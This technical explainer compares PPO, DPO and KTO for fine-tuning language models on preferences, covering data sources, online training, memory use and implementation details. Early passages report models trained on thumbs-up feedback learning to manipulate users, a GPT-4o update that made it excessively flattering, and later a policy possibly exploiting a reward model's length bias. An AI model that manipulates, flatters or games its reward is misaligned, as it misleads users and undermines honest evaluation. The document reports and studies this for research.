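The reward model predicted users' reactions accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the actual reaction rate. But reactions measure something narrower than quality. They often came at the end of friendly conversations, and users rarely gave them to a refusal, even a justified one. *WildReward* (2026) found the same problem with refusals in a public collection of chatbot conversations.

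Nie and colleagues found several more biases when they tried to predict thumbs-up reactions. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learned to favour long answers over questions. The proportion of positive labels also varied by topic, so the model could predict a thumbs-up by detecting romantic role-play, regardless of the response's quality. The researchers stopped using these predictions as a direct training reward and kept them only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

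Pairs avoid some of these biases. Both responses follow the same prompt and conversation, so the topic and the user's mood affect them equally and largely cancel, much as Z(x) does in DPO. KTO lacks this protection when each prompt has one label. If users rate responses generously on one topic and harshly on another, KTO will reinforce mediocre responses on the first and suppress good responses on the second.

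Some biases affect every format, however. People can prefer flattery whether they are comparing two responses or giving one a thumbs up or down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) repeatedly applied KTO to simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and produced models that manipulated users. The paper attributes this to imperfect feedback and predicts that other training methods would have the same effect.

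OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and the company withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

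## Where do the prompts and responses come from?

For PPO, a developer supplies only prompts, because the policy writes the responses during training. Standard DPO and KTO need prompts and responses that somebody has already judged, often written by other models. A developer can choose the prompts, the responses and the starting model separately.

| | Prompts | Responses | Usual starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
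| PPO | Any, with no labels | Written by the current policy | SFT model |
| Standard DPO | Those in the preference dataset | Stored pairs, from any source | SFT model |
| Standard KTO | Those in the labelled dataset | Stored single responses, from any source | SFT model, sometimes the pretrained model |
| Online DPO or KTO | Any, if a reward model or test can judge the answers | Written by the current policy or a recent version | SFT model |

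PPO also depends on stored responses indirectly, because its reward model is usually trained on them. When Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO, both methods used the same labelled pairs, but only PPO also used text that the policy generated during training.

### Prompts without labels

A reward model can score an answer to any prompt, so PPO can train on prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues tested how much this helps with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. After SFT, it solved 46% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They ran PPO with prompts from GSM8K's training set, mathematical prompts from other sources, or a random sample from UltraFeedback. They repeated each run with four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of data.

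The best combination, GSM8K prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, reached 62%. The prompts don't explain the whole 16-point gain, because PPO reached 58% with a reward model of the same size and about 61,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback.

Unfamiliar prompts were less useful with weaker reward models. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of mathematical prompts than with prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers suspect that it could not accurately score answers to questions unlike those in its training data. Unlabelled prompts are easy to obtain, but they are useful only where the reward model is reliable.

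Ivison and colleagues also tried to improve the model's general ability by replacing some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematical and coding ones. The average over 11 benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. When they repeated this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. That was one run, and something else may have gone wrong, but none of the five comparisons showed a general benefit.

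### Matching the starting model to the data

DPO and KTO can train on text that the policy would almost never generate, which may have little effect on what it does generate. Suppose the policy gives a stored response from another model a log-probability of −150, but gives about −80 to a typical response of its own. DPO raises the stored response's log-probability to −130. If the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change and beta is 0.1, the margin is now 2 and the loss is low. Yet the stored response is still e⁵⁰ times less likely than one of the policy's own. The policy's behaviour changes only if the training generalises, through the shared network weights, to the kind of text it normally produces.

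Xu and colleagues studied this mismatch with SafeRLHF, a dataset whose pairs have separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They wanted a model that put safety first, so they preferred the more helpful response only when both were safe, and otherwise preferred the safer one. They started with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers from a different source.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
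|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
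| PPO, starting from SFT on Alpaca | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, starting from the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

*The helpfulness score comes from the dataset's own evaluation model and is relative to the model released with the dataset.*

An extra round of SFT on the safe responses brought the starting model closer to the data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe then raised it by another 24 points without any new responses, so the mismatch between model and data was only part of the problem. When both responses are unsafe, DPO still learns to favour one of them. Removing the pairs with two safe responses also had the drawback of discarding the only labels that depended on helpfulness.

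The starting model barely affected PPO's safety rate, although it did affect helpfulness. The policy generated its own responses with either starting model, so PPO could not have the kind of mismatch that hurt DPO.

### Can KTO skip supervised fine-tuning?

SFT on the preferred responses makes stored data more probable under the policy, which helps explain why DPO usually follows SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO depended less on SFT. On Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO was the only method they compared that did about as well alone as after SFT. Without SFT, models trained with DPO gave much longer responses, rambled and invented whole conversations. KTO kept the average length roughly constant, which the researchers suggest may explain its advantage.

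Their later results are more mixed. On Llama-3 8B, skipping SFT changed the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by only 0.1 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 2.3. It slightly raised the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored higher on AlpacaEval without SFT (16.6 against 13.0) but much lower on BBH (20.4 against 32.4). Its developers had already trained that model to follow instructions, so the experiment skipped only an additional round. The runs with and without SFT also used different beta settings.

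Skipping SFT therefore seems possible for a sufficiently capable model, but it carries some risk. It also makes the pretrained model the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher beta, between 0.1 and 1, for smaller models trained with KTO without SFT first.

### Online and iterated DPO

Nothing in the DPO loss requires old responses. A developer can run it on fresh ones as follows:

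1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each from the policy.
3. Score them with a reward model, or with a test of whether the answer is correct.
4. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss, and begin again.

KTO can use the same loop but skip step 4, because each response gets its own desirable or undesirable label. Training is fully *online* if the developer samples new responses for every update. In *iterated* DPO, the developer samples a large set of responses, trains on all of it, and then samples again. Both approaches require the sampling, and usually the reward model, that standard DPO avoids.

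Xu and colleagues started their iterated rounds from the model with extra SFT. In each round, the latest model generated new responses and became the new reference model, while a learned reward model labelled the responses. One round reached a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the full set of stored pairs, and two rounds matched PPO's, but helpfulness stayed well below PPO's. The new pairs differed from the stored ones in both their responses and their labeller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

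In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of how fresh the responses were. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates before the latest policy replaced the one generating responses. For comparison, they ran GRPO, a relative of PPO. A program checked answers to mathematical problems, and a reward model scored answers to general instructions.

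| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| DPO, writer never updated | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 58.1 | 59.1 |

*AlpacaEval scores are win rates adjusted for length, with GPT-4o as the judge.*

Even the offline run used responses from the starting model, so the gap must come from those responses becoming outdated as the policy changed, not from another model's style. The mathematical results are more reliable than the general-instruction results because the program checked the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that, on general instructions, the policy may have exploited the reward model's bias toward long responses, though AlpacaEval's length adjustment should remove some of that effect.

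The responses did not have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the response generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step (58.9 on MATH-500), although the same interval was too unstable for general instructions with the settings used. PPO also uses slightly outdated responses when it takes several gradient steps on one batch. Online and offline training are therefore two ends of a scale, and DPO can be run almost anywhere on it.

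There is less evidence for online KTO. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with online and offline versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO. On instruction following, the online versions beat a strong model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as the offline versions did.

### Why would fresh responses help?

It is not obvious that fresh responses should help. Unless a person or a reliable test judges them, their labels come from a reward model trained on the same stored comparisons DPO could have used directly. In that case, sampling adds no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy from the same data.

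**Distance from the starting model.** One explanation is that the starting model may rarely write good responses, so stored samples contain few of them. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based on length. They kept the batch size for each gradient step fixed but varied how many responses the policy wrote at a time, so larger collections were more out of date by the time training had used them up.

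Fresher samples gave faster learning and better results when the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model seldom wrote, but made almost no difference when the reward favoured the dataset's average length. Freshness mattered more when the researchers also skewed the preference data away from what the starting model would write. Fresh samples also did better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a more realistic reward. Fresh responses are therefore most useful when the desired behaviour is far from the model's current behaviour.

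Tajwar and colleagues found that a *negative gradient*, an update that lowers the probability of a bad response, has a benefit separate from that of fresh sampling. They argue that methods that only imitate good responses, and so lack a negative gradient, spread probability over all the good responses, while fresh sampling and negative gradients both help the policy concentrate quickly on some of them. The two benefits add to each other.

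Negative gradients help explain why DPO and PPO beat imitation, but not why online DPO beats offline DPO, since both versions train the model to make the rejected response less likely.

Another answer is **coverage**. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs data covering a wider range of responses than RLHF does. Raheja and Pochhi use this theorem to explain why PPO tends to do better when the preference data lack variety. The simplest version of the idea is that online training covers a wider range of responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests this version directly.

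They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human judges, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters. For a fair comparison, they evaluated policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training did better on all four datasets, although the researchers had tuned only the offline runs extensively.

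They then trained a new policy offline on all the labelled response pairs from the online run, in shuffled order. It did little better than ordinary offline training, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that slightly stale responses are good enough.

Offline training still did worse than online training when the stored responses were better. When the final online policy generated both responses in every pair, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. It improved more when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, and so resembled what the policy generated at the start of training.

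These results are evidence against the idea that online training performs better only because its data is more varied. They are weaker evidence against Song and colleagues' theorem, because an offline policy trained on the shuffled data could still shift probability to responses outside that data, even though it covered everything the online policy had generated.

Tang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of three datasets, while ordinary offline data narrowed it more slowly. Coverage may therefore matter more, and order less, for models larger than those in their main experiments.

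Coverage in these studies is a fixed property of a dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) instead analyses how it changes during training. With large enough batches, each DPO update moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next responses cover the important region better and the next update has a smaller error. The paper proves that this can give online DPO an exponential advantage over any method that samples only from the starting model. This would also explain the shuffling result, because each batch is useful mainly to the policy at that point in training.

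### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that it is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one. In their maze example, judging routes only requires learning that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning the best policy directly from examples requires evidence about which way to turn in every part of the maze.

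According to this explanation, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that satisfies it. Offline DPO has to learn the policy directly, so its search includes many policies that would not satisfy any simple rule. DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty, because it is a sum over tokens, and each token's probability has to reflect everything that might follow it.

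To test this, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both online and offline with the same settings and starting model. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and the worst. Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO with no new human judgements also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

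Several rival explanations did poorly in the same experiments:

- *More training examples.* Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- *A better hold on the reference model.* Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
- *More varied data for the reward model.* Online DPO still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries.

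Separate reward models predicted preferences better than the policies' implicit rewards, even on familiar kinds of data. Swamy and colleagues say their theory explains this, since the simpler function should be easier to learn. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as a large one, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

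Their theory predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. They tried two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training added about one percentage point. In the other case, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge would need to know the human summary to apply this measure, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case, even though a second pass of offline DPO showed that some improvement was still possible.

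Both predictions held, but other explanations predict much the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored data cover them better and a policy has less room to drift. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model without access to the human summary will often mislabel fresh responses, and training on those labels should not help under any theory. The experiments make the ease of judging responses a serious candidate explanation, but they do not rule out coverage.

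### Can stored data catch up?

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on prospect theory's weighting function. They argue that a policy's own samples are closer to what people think the policy can produce than stored responses are. If so, fresh samples help only because they approximate human perception, and a suitable loss should achieve the same with old data.

They therefore made two changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO. Every few steps they reset the reference model to a recent version of the policy, and they clipped each token's probability ratio before computing the loss. On instruction following, the modified losses performed as well as online training while using the same stored data, and ran up to six times faster. On mathematics, the modified version of GRPO needed fresh samples up to 64 times less often without doing worse.

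The results are of practical interest whether or not the psychology is right, because resetting the reference model and limiting each update could also help for ordinary optimisation reasons. The method works fully only if the stored responses are already likely under the reference model. Xu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues found something similar for unmodified losses, where stored data help most when the starting model could have generated them.

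The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can work only with responses the model produces, so it mostly reshapes existing abilities and adds few new ones. If every attempt at a problem fails, an online method has no success to reinforce, whereas DPO or KTO could still train on a stored solution. Xu and colleagues tried this on programming problems, using correct solutions from the dataset whenever all five of the model's own attempts had failed. The trained model solved fewer problems than the SFT model it started from, perhaps because those solutions were again text the model would rarely have written.

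## How many networks does each method use?

A standard PPO run loads four networks and updates two of them, while DPO and KTO load two and update one. The update counts exclude networks that developers train beforehand.

| | PPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained earlier | SFT model, reward model | SFT model | SFT model, sometimes none |
| Loaded during training | Policy, value model, reward model, reference model | Policy, reference model | Policy, reference model |
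| Updated during training | Policy, value model | Policy | Policy |

PPO's four networks usually start as copies of two models. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common set-up, in which the policy and the reference model are copies of the SFT model, and the value model is a copy of the reward model. It calls four networks the minimum, while *Back to Basics* says PPO needs "up to" four. Developers can add or remove networks, so four is neither a strict minimum nor a strict maximum.

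PPO also compares the policy with the old policy that generated the current batch. This doesn't require a fifth network, because the software can record the old policy's log-probabilities before the updates begin.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A network takes much more memory to train than to run. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted what a computer stores for each parameter in mixed-precision training with Adam. Mixed-precision training does most calculations with 16-bit numbers but keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights. Adam is a widely used optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

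| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure of 16 bytes. A frozen network needs only its 16-bit weights, or 14 GB, so the totals are:

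- PPO: 2 × 112 + 2 × 14 = 252 GB
- DPO or KTO: 112 + 14 = 126 GB

This calculation assumes that all the networks have 7 billion parameters, that training changes every weight of the policy and value model, and that the networks share no weights. The total covers one copy of everything. Ordinary data-parallel training keeps a full copy on every graphics card, but Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced a method that can split one copy across all the cards. Split across eight cards, one copy would take up 31.5 GB per card for PPO and about 16 GB for DPO or KTO.

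The totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores to compute gradients. These can take more memory than everything in the table. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights, gradients and optimiser data at 24 GB, and the activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Recomputing most activations when needed reduced the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increased computation by about a third. PPO also needs memory for generating responses, which DPO and KTO do not need if they train on stored data.

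Training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO was too expensive for Santacroce and colleagues to try, so they extrapolated from smaller runs and estimated that the networks would need 112 GB per card. This is less than half the figure above, possibly because their software can split optimiser data across several cards.

### Networks of different sizes

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO only if its four networks are the same size. InstructGPT's policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward and value models had only 6 billion each. By the same accounting, the policy and reference model, which both methods load, would need 3,150 GB. PPO's reward and value models would add 108 GB, or about 3%.

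The reward model can also be larger than the policy. Ivison and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter policies with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which takes 140 GB even when frozen. A value model initialized from that reward model would need 1,120 GB to train, more than five times as much as the policy.

### Dropping the reward model or the value model

A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments with PPO on programming problems. This removes the earlier stage of training a reward model, but it saves only 14 GB of the 252 GB of memory needed during PPO. The value model takes much more memory, 112 GB, because PPO has to train it.

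The policy and value model can share a *backbone*, meaning all the layers except the last. The shared network has two output layers, one for the next token and one for the predicted reward. This reduces the total memory to about 140 GB, but every update that improves the value predictions also changes the policy.

GRPO and RLOO (short for REINFORCE leave-one-out) drop the value model altogether and take the baseline from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. For a group of k responses with rewards r₁ to r_k, the advantages are

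$$\hat A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)},\qquad \hat A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is about 0.42, so GRPO gives the best response an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero. RLOO compares each response with the average of the other three, which gives +0.8, −0.8 and zero. Within a group, the two formulas differ only in scale. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update.

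*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. RLOO leaves the penalty in the reward and treats the whole response as one action. In their basic forms, GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas PPO's value model lets the advantage vary from token to token. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a solution, so the advantage can vary within a response without a value model.

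Both methods save memory but need more samples per prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 responses to each question. DeepSeek still used GRPO again for a much larger model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that GRPO avoids a value model that is typically the same size as the policy.

Some evidence suggests that a value model matters less for language models than PPO's design implies. *Back to Basics* trained Llama-7B on dialogue data with PPO and varied lambda, the setting that controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's predictions. The reward was highest with lambda at 1, where the value model serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as lambda decreased. The experiment used fairly short responses, scored at the end, so it doesn't settle whether a better value model would help with long chains of reasoning.

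Published counts for GRPO and RLOO are sometimes wrong. *Aligning to What?* (2025) lists RLOO's networks as the policy, reference model and reward model, but says this is two fewer than PPO, when it is one fewer by the usual count. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as needing no reward model, although *DeepSeekMath* used one. GRPO removes only the value model, but developers often combine it with automatic checks of the answer, which replace the reward model.

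### Dropping the reference model

In standard DPO, the responses and the reference model are both fixed before training starts. A developer can therefore run the reference model over the dataset once, save the log-probabilities and remove the model from memory. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offers this as an option. Each response needs only one saved number, so the data for the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback take up less than a megabyte, compared with 14 GB for the reference model.

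Hugging Face's version of KTO has the same option. It keeps the examples in a fixed order so that the mismatched pairs used for the reference point stay the same. Precomputing doesn't work if the reference model changes during training, and PPO and online DPO can't use it because they generate their responses during training.

PPO and GRPO need a reference model unless the developer drops the KL penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on automatically checked answers, with beta, the weight on the KL penalty, set to zero. The developers still used a reference model to record the KL divergence, but the divergence didn't affect the updates.

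Other methods change the loss so that it never needs a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi list two relatives of DPO that do this:

- *SimPO* replaces the implicit reward with beta times the response's average log-probability per token. It also requires the preferred response to win by a set margin.
- *ORPO* adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so it also removes the need for a separate SFT stage.

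Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a similar change to KTO by treating the reference model as if it gave every response the same probability. This version compares a response's log-probability with the policy's average log-probability. It did worse than standard KTO but better than DPO on GSM8K and BBH, and scored slightly below DPO on a general-knowledge test and a programming test. Changing the weight on desirable examples from 1.75 to either 1.5 or 2.0 lowered its GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

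With these changes, the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model depends less on the method's name than on how the developer sets it up:

| Set-up | Networks trained | Networks frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| PPO with program tests | 2 | 1 | 238 GB |
| PPO, policy and value model sharing a backbone | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
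| Online DPO or KTO with a reward model | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| DPO or KTO, standard | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO with program tests | 1 | 1 | 126 GB |
| DPO or KTO with saved reference log-probabilities | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO with program tests and no KL penalty | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |

*All networks have 7 billion parameters. The figures leave out activations and the memory for generating responses.*

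Online DPO with a reward model loads the same three networks as GRPO, so the count of two usually listed for DPO applies only to training on stored responses. The count of four usually listed for PPO doesn't apply to the newer methods that replaced the value model.

### Small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces memory much further. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called an *adapter*, that modify the network's calculations. Only the adapter then needs gradients and optimiser data. An adapter with 40 million parameters, for example, would need about 0.6 GB, compared with 112 GB for training a whole 7-billion-parameter network.

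Adapters also make a separate reference model unnecessary. The original weights never change, so switching the adapter off restores the model the policy started from. According to Mintlify's *peft integration* guide, Hugging Face's DPO software does this automatically. The base model must be the one that training is meant to start from. If a developer also used an adapter for SFT, switching off all adapters would give the model from before SFT.

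Santacroce and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO. Switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model, and switching off the value model's adapter recovers the reward model, so PPO needs two full networks instead of four. Their Hydra-PPO method uses one full network for all four models. They first trained this network with two output layers, one for writing responses and one for scoring them, and then added one adapter for the policy and another for the value model.

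For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the networks took 53.2 GB with adapters on four separate copies and 15.9 GB with Hydra-PPO. DPO with an adapter would need about 14 GB for its base model. PPO's extra networks therefore add very little memory with Hydra-PPO, although activations and text generation still increase memory use.

GPT-4 compared the responses of models trained in these ways on four datasets. Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for PPO with four separate copies. With a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model and two datasets, Hydra-PPO had the lower win rate, 52.3% compared with 56.6%. Sharing the full network therefore did not consistently lower the win rate. But when the policy and value model also shared one adapter, the win rate fell to 46.5% for the larger model and 47.5% for the smaller one. The researchers suspect that sharing the adapter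 made PPO's training less stable.

### One response or two

DPO and KTO load the same networks but use them differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a batch of KTO examples takes less memory than a batch with the same number of DPO pairs. KTO uses less memory here because it processes half as many responses.

KTO needs more computation per response than DPO. DPO runs the policy and the reference model once on each response, then runs a backward pass through the policy to compute the gradient. KTO does the same, but it also runs both networks on a mismatched response to estimate the reference point. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so each response takes the equivalent of about four forward passes in DPO and six in KTO. Saving the reference model's log-probabilities in advance lowers these to three and four, and setting the reference point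 to zero removes the difference.

The mismatched responses add little to peak memory, because no gradient passes through the reference point and so the software doesn't have to store their activations. But KTO needs at least two examples to form a mismatched pair, so its smallest possible batch contains two responses, the same as a single DPO pair. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples on each device.

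## How hard is each method to implement and run?

DPO and KTO need little more than a new loss function in the training program developers already use for SFT. PPO also needs a system that generates and scores responses, and that system must be updated as the policy changes. Libraries now handle much of this work, but generation still takes time, and small coding mistakes can ruin a training run with any of the three methods.

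### One update in pseudocode

In the code below, `log_ratio(x, y)` runs the policy and the reference model on response y to prompt x and returns the log-ratio. One DPO update looks like this:

```
for x, preferred, rejected in batch:
    margin = beta * (log_ratio(x, preferred) - log_ratio(x, rejected))
    loss += -log(sigmoid(margin))
update the policy to reduce loss / batch_size
```

KTO adds the reference point and treats each response separately:

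```
z0 = max(0, average of log_ratio(x[i], y[i+1]))   # mismatched, no gradient
for x, y, desirable in batch:
    d = beta * (log_ratio(x, y) - z0)
    if desirable: loss += w_D * (1 - sigmoid(d))
    else:         loss += w_U * (1 - sigmoid(-d))
update the policy to reduce loss / batch_size
```

PPO has to create its training data before it can compute a loss:

```
copy the policy's weights to the text generator
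y   = generator's response to each prompt x
old = policy's log-probability for each token of y
ref = reference model's log-probability for each token of y
V   = value model's prediction at each token
r   = -beta * (old - ref)
r[last token] += reward model's score for (x, y)
A = GAE(r, V);  target = A + V;  A = whiten(A)
for each gradient step:
    ratio = exp(policy's current log-probability - old)
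    policy_loss = -average(min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * A))
    value_loss  = average((value model's new prediction - target)^2) / 2
    update both models to reduce policy_loss + 0.1 * value_loss
```

The first line is needed because fast text generation usually runs in separate software with its own copy of the policy, and that copy needs the new weights after each round of updates. Online DPO and KTO require the same copying, generation and scoring. They omit only PPO's value model and advantage calculation.

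### The choices in a PPO implementation

The pseudocode leaves many decisions open. Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO code with four earlier open-source versions, called Quark, Rainier/Crystal, FG-RLHF and AlpacaFarm:

| Choice | What it means | Versions that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Value model starts from the reward model | The alternative is to start from the SFT or pretrained model | 2 of 5 |
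| Penalty for unfinished responses | A fixed low reward if the response hits the length limit | 1 of 5 |
| Reward normalisation | Puts the reward model's scores on a standard scale | 3 of 5 |
| Reward whitening | Rescales the token rewards within each batch | 4 of 5 |
| Advantage whitening | Gives each batch's advantages a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Adaptive KL control | Adjusts beta during training | 1 of 5 |
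| KL clamping | Restricts the values that the KL penalty can take | 1 of 5 |
| Several responses per prompt | The alternative is one | 1 of 5 |

The five versions agree on only one of the eight choices, and no two have the same combination. Papers that report results for "PPO" may therefore be describing noticeably different programs.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It documents 25 details that a developer has to get right. Only six concern the PPO stage itself, while ten concern the reward model, six data preparation, and three SFT and the general set-up. Much of PPO's reputation for complexity therefore comes from the rest of the pipeline.

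One detail is turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy gives the same response a different probability each time. The ratio in PPO's objective then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

The implementation also has to read the reward model's score at the token that ends the response. Training adjusts the score only at that token, so scores elsewhere are meaningless. In one example, the score was 0.65 at the end, −1.83 two tokens earlier, and between −4 and −7 near the start.

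An unfinished response has no valid score, so some developers assign it a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues used −1, and Ivison and colleagues used a large negative number such as −10. The right value depends on the reward model's scale. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model gave the SFT model's summary −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so an unfinished summary given −1 would score higher than either.

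Some implementation choices also change the model's behaviour. Reward whitening made Huang and colleagues' models write shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. Ivison and colleagues didn't use whitening. They also skipped reward normalisation, because their training worked well with reward models whose scores had very different ranges.

### What can go wrong in DPO and KTO code

DPO and KTO avoid those choices, but their short loss functions still depend on correct log-probabilities. A mistake in computing them usually doesn't crash the program, so the only sign may be a model that performs worse than expected.

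**Masking.** The log-probability should include the response's tokens but not the prompt or the padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch the same length. Including the prompt by mistake does no harm in standard DPO, because both responses follow the same prompt and the extra terms cancel, as Z(x) does. In KTO these terms don't cancel, so training also makes the prompt itself more or less probable. Including padding can harm both methods.

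Many programs use the same token for padding and for the end of a text. Huang and colleagues advise against this because code that masks out padding may also mask out the real ending, in which case the model never learns to stop. Hugging Face uses the end token as padding if the developer hasn't set another one. This is safe only if the code identifies padding by its position rather than by its token.

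Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, while some variants average them. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses are each 200 tokens long and have summed log-ratios of +20 and −10 against the reference model. With beta at 0.1, summing gives a margin of 3, and the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.05. Averaging gives a margin of 0.015 and a weight of about 0.496, almost unchanged from the start.

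An averaged loss therefore needs a much larger beta. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried betas from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2 to 8 for SimPO, which averages. Hugging Face's DPO software includes both versions among more than a dozen losses and uses the sum by default.

**Chat templates.** Chat models use special markers around each message. Hugging Face's software adds them automatically if the dataset stores conversations as lists of messages. If the dataset contains plain text, the developer has to add them, or the model will be trained on a different format from the one it receives in use.

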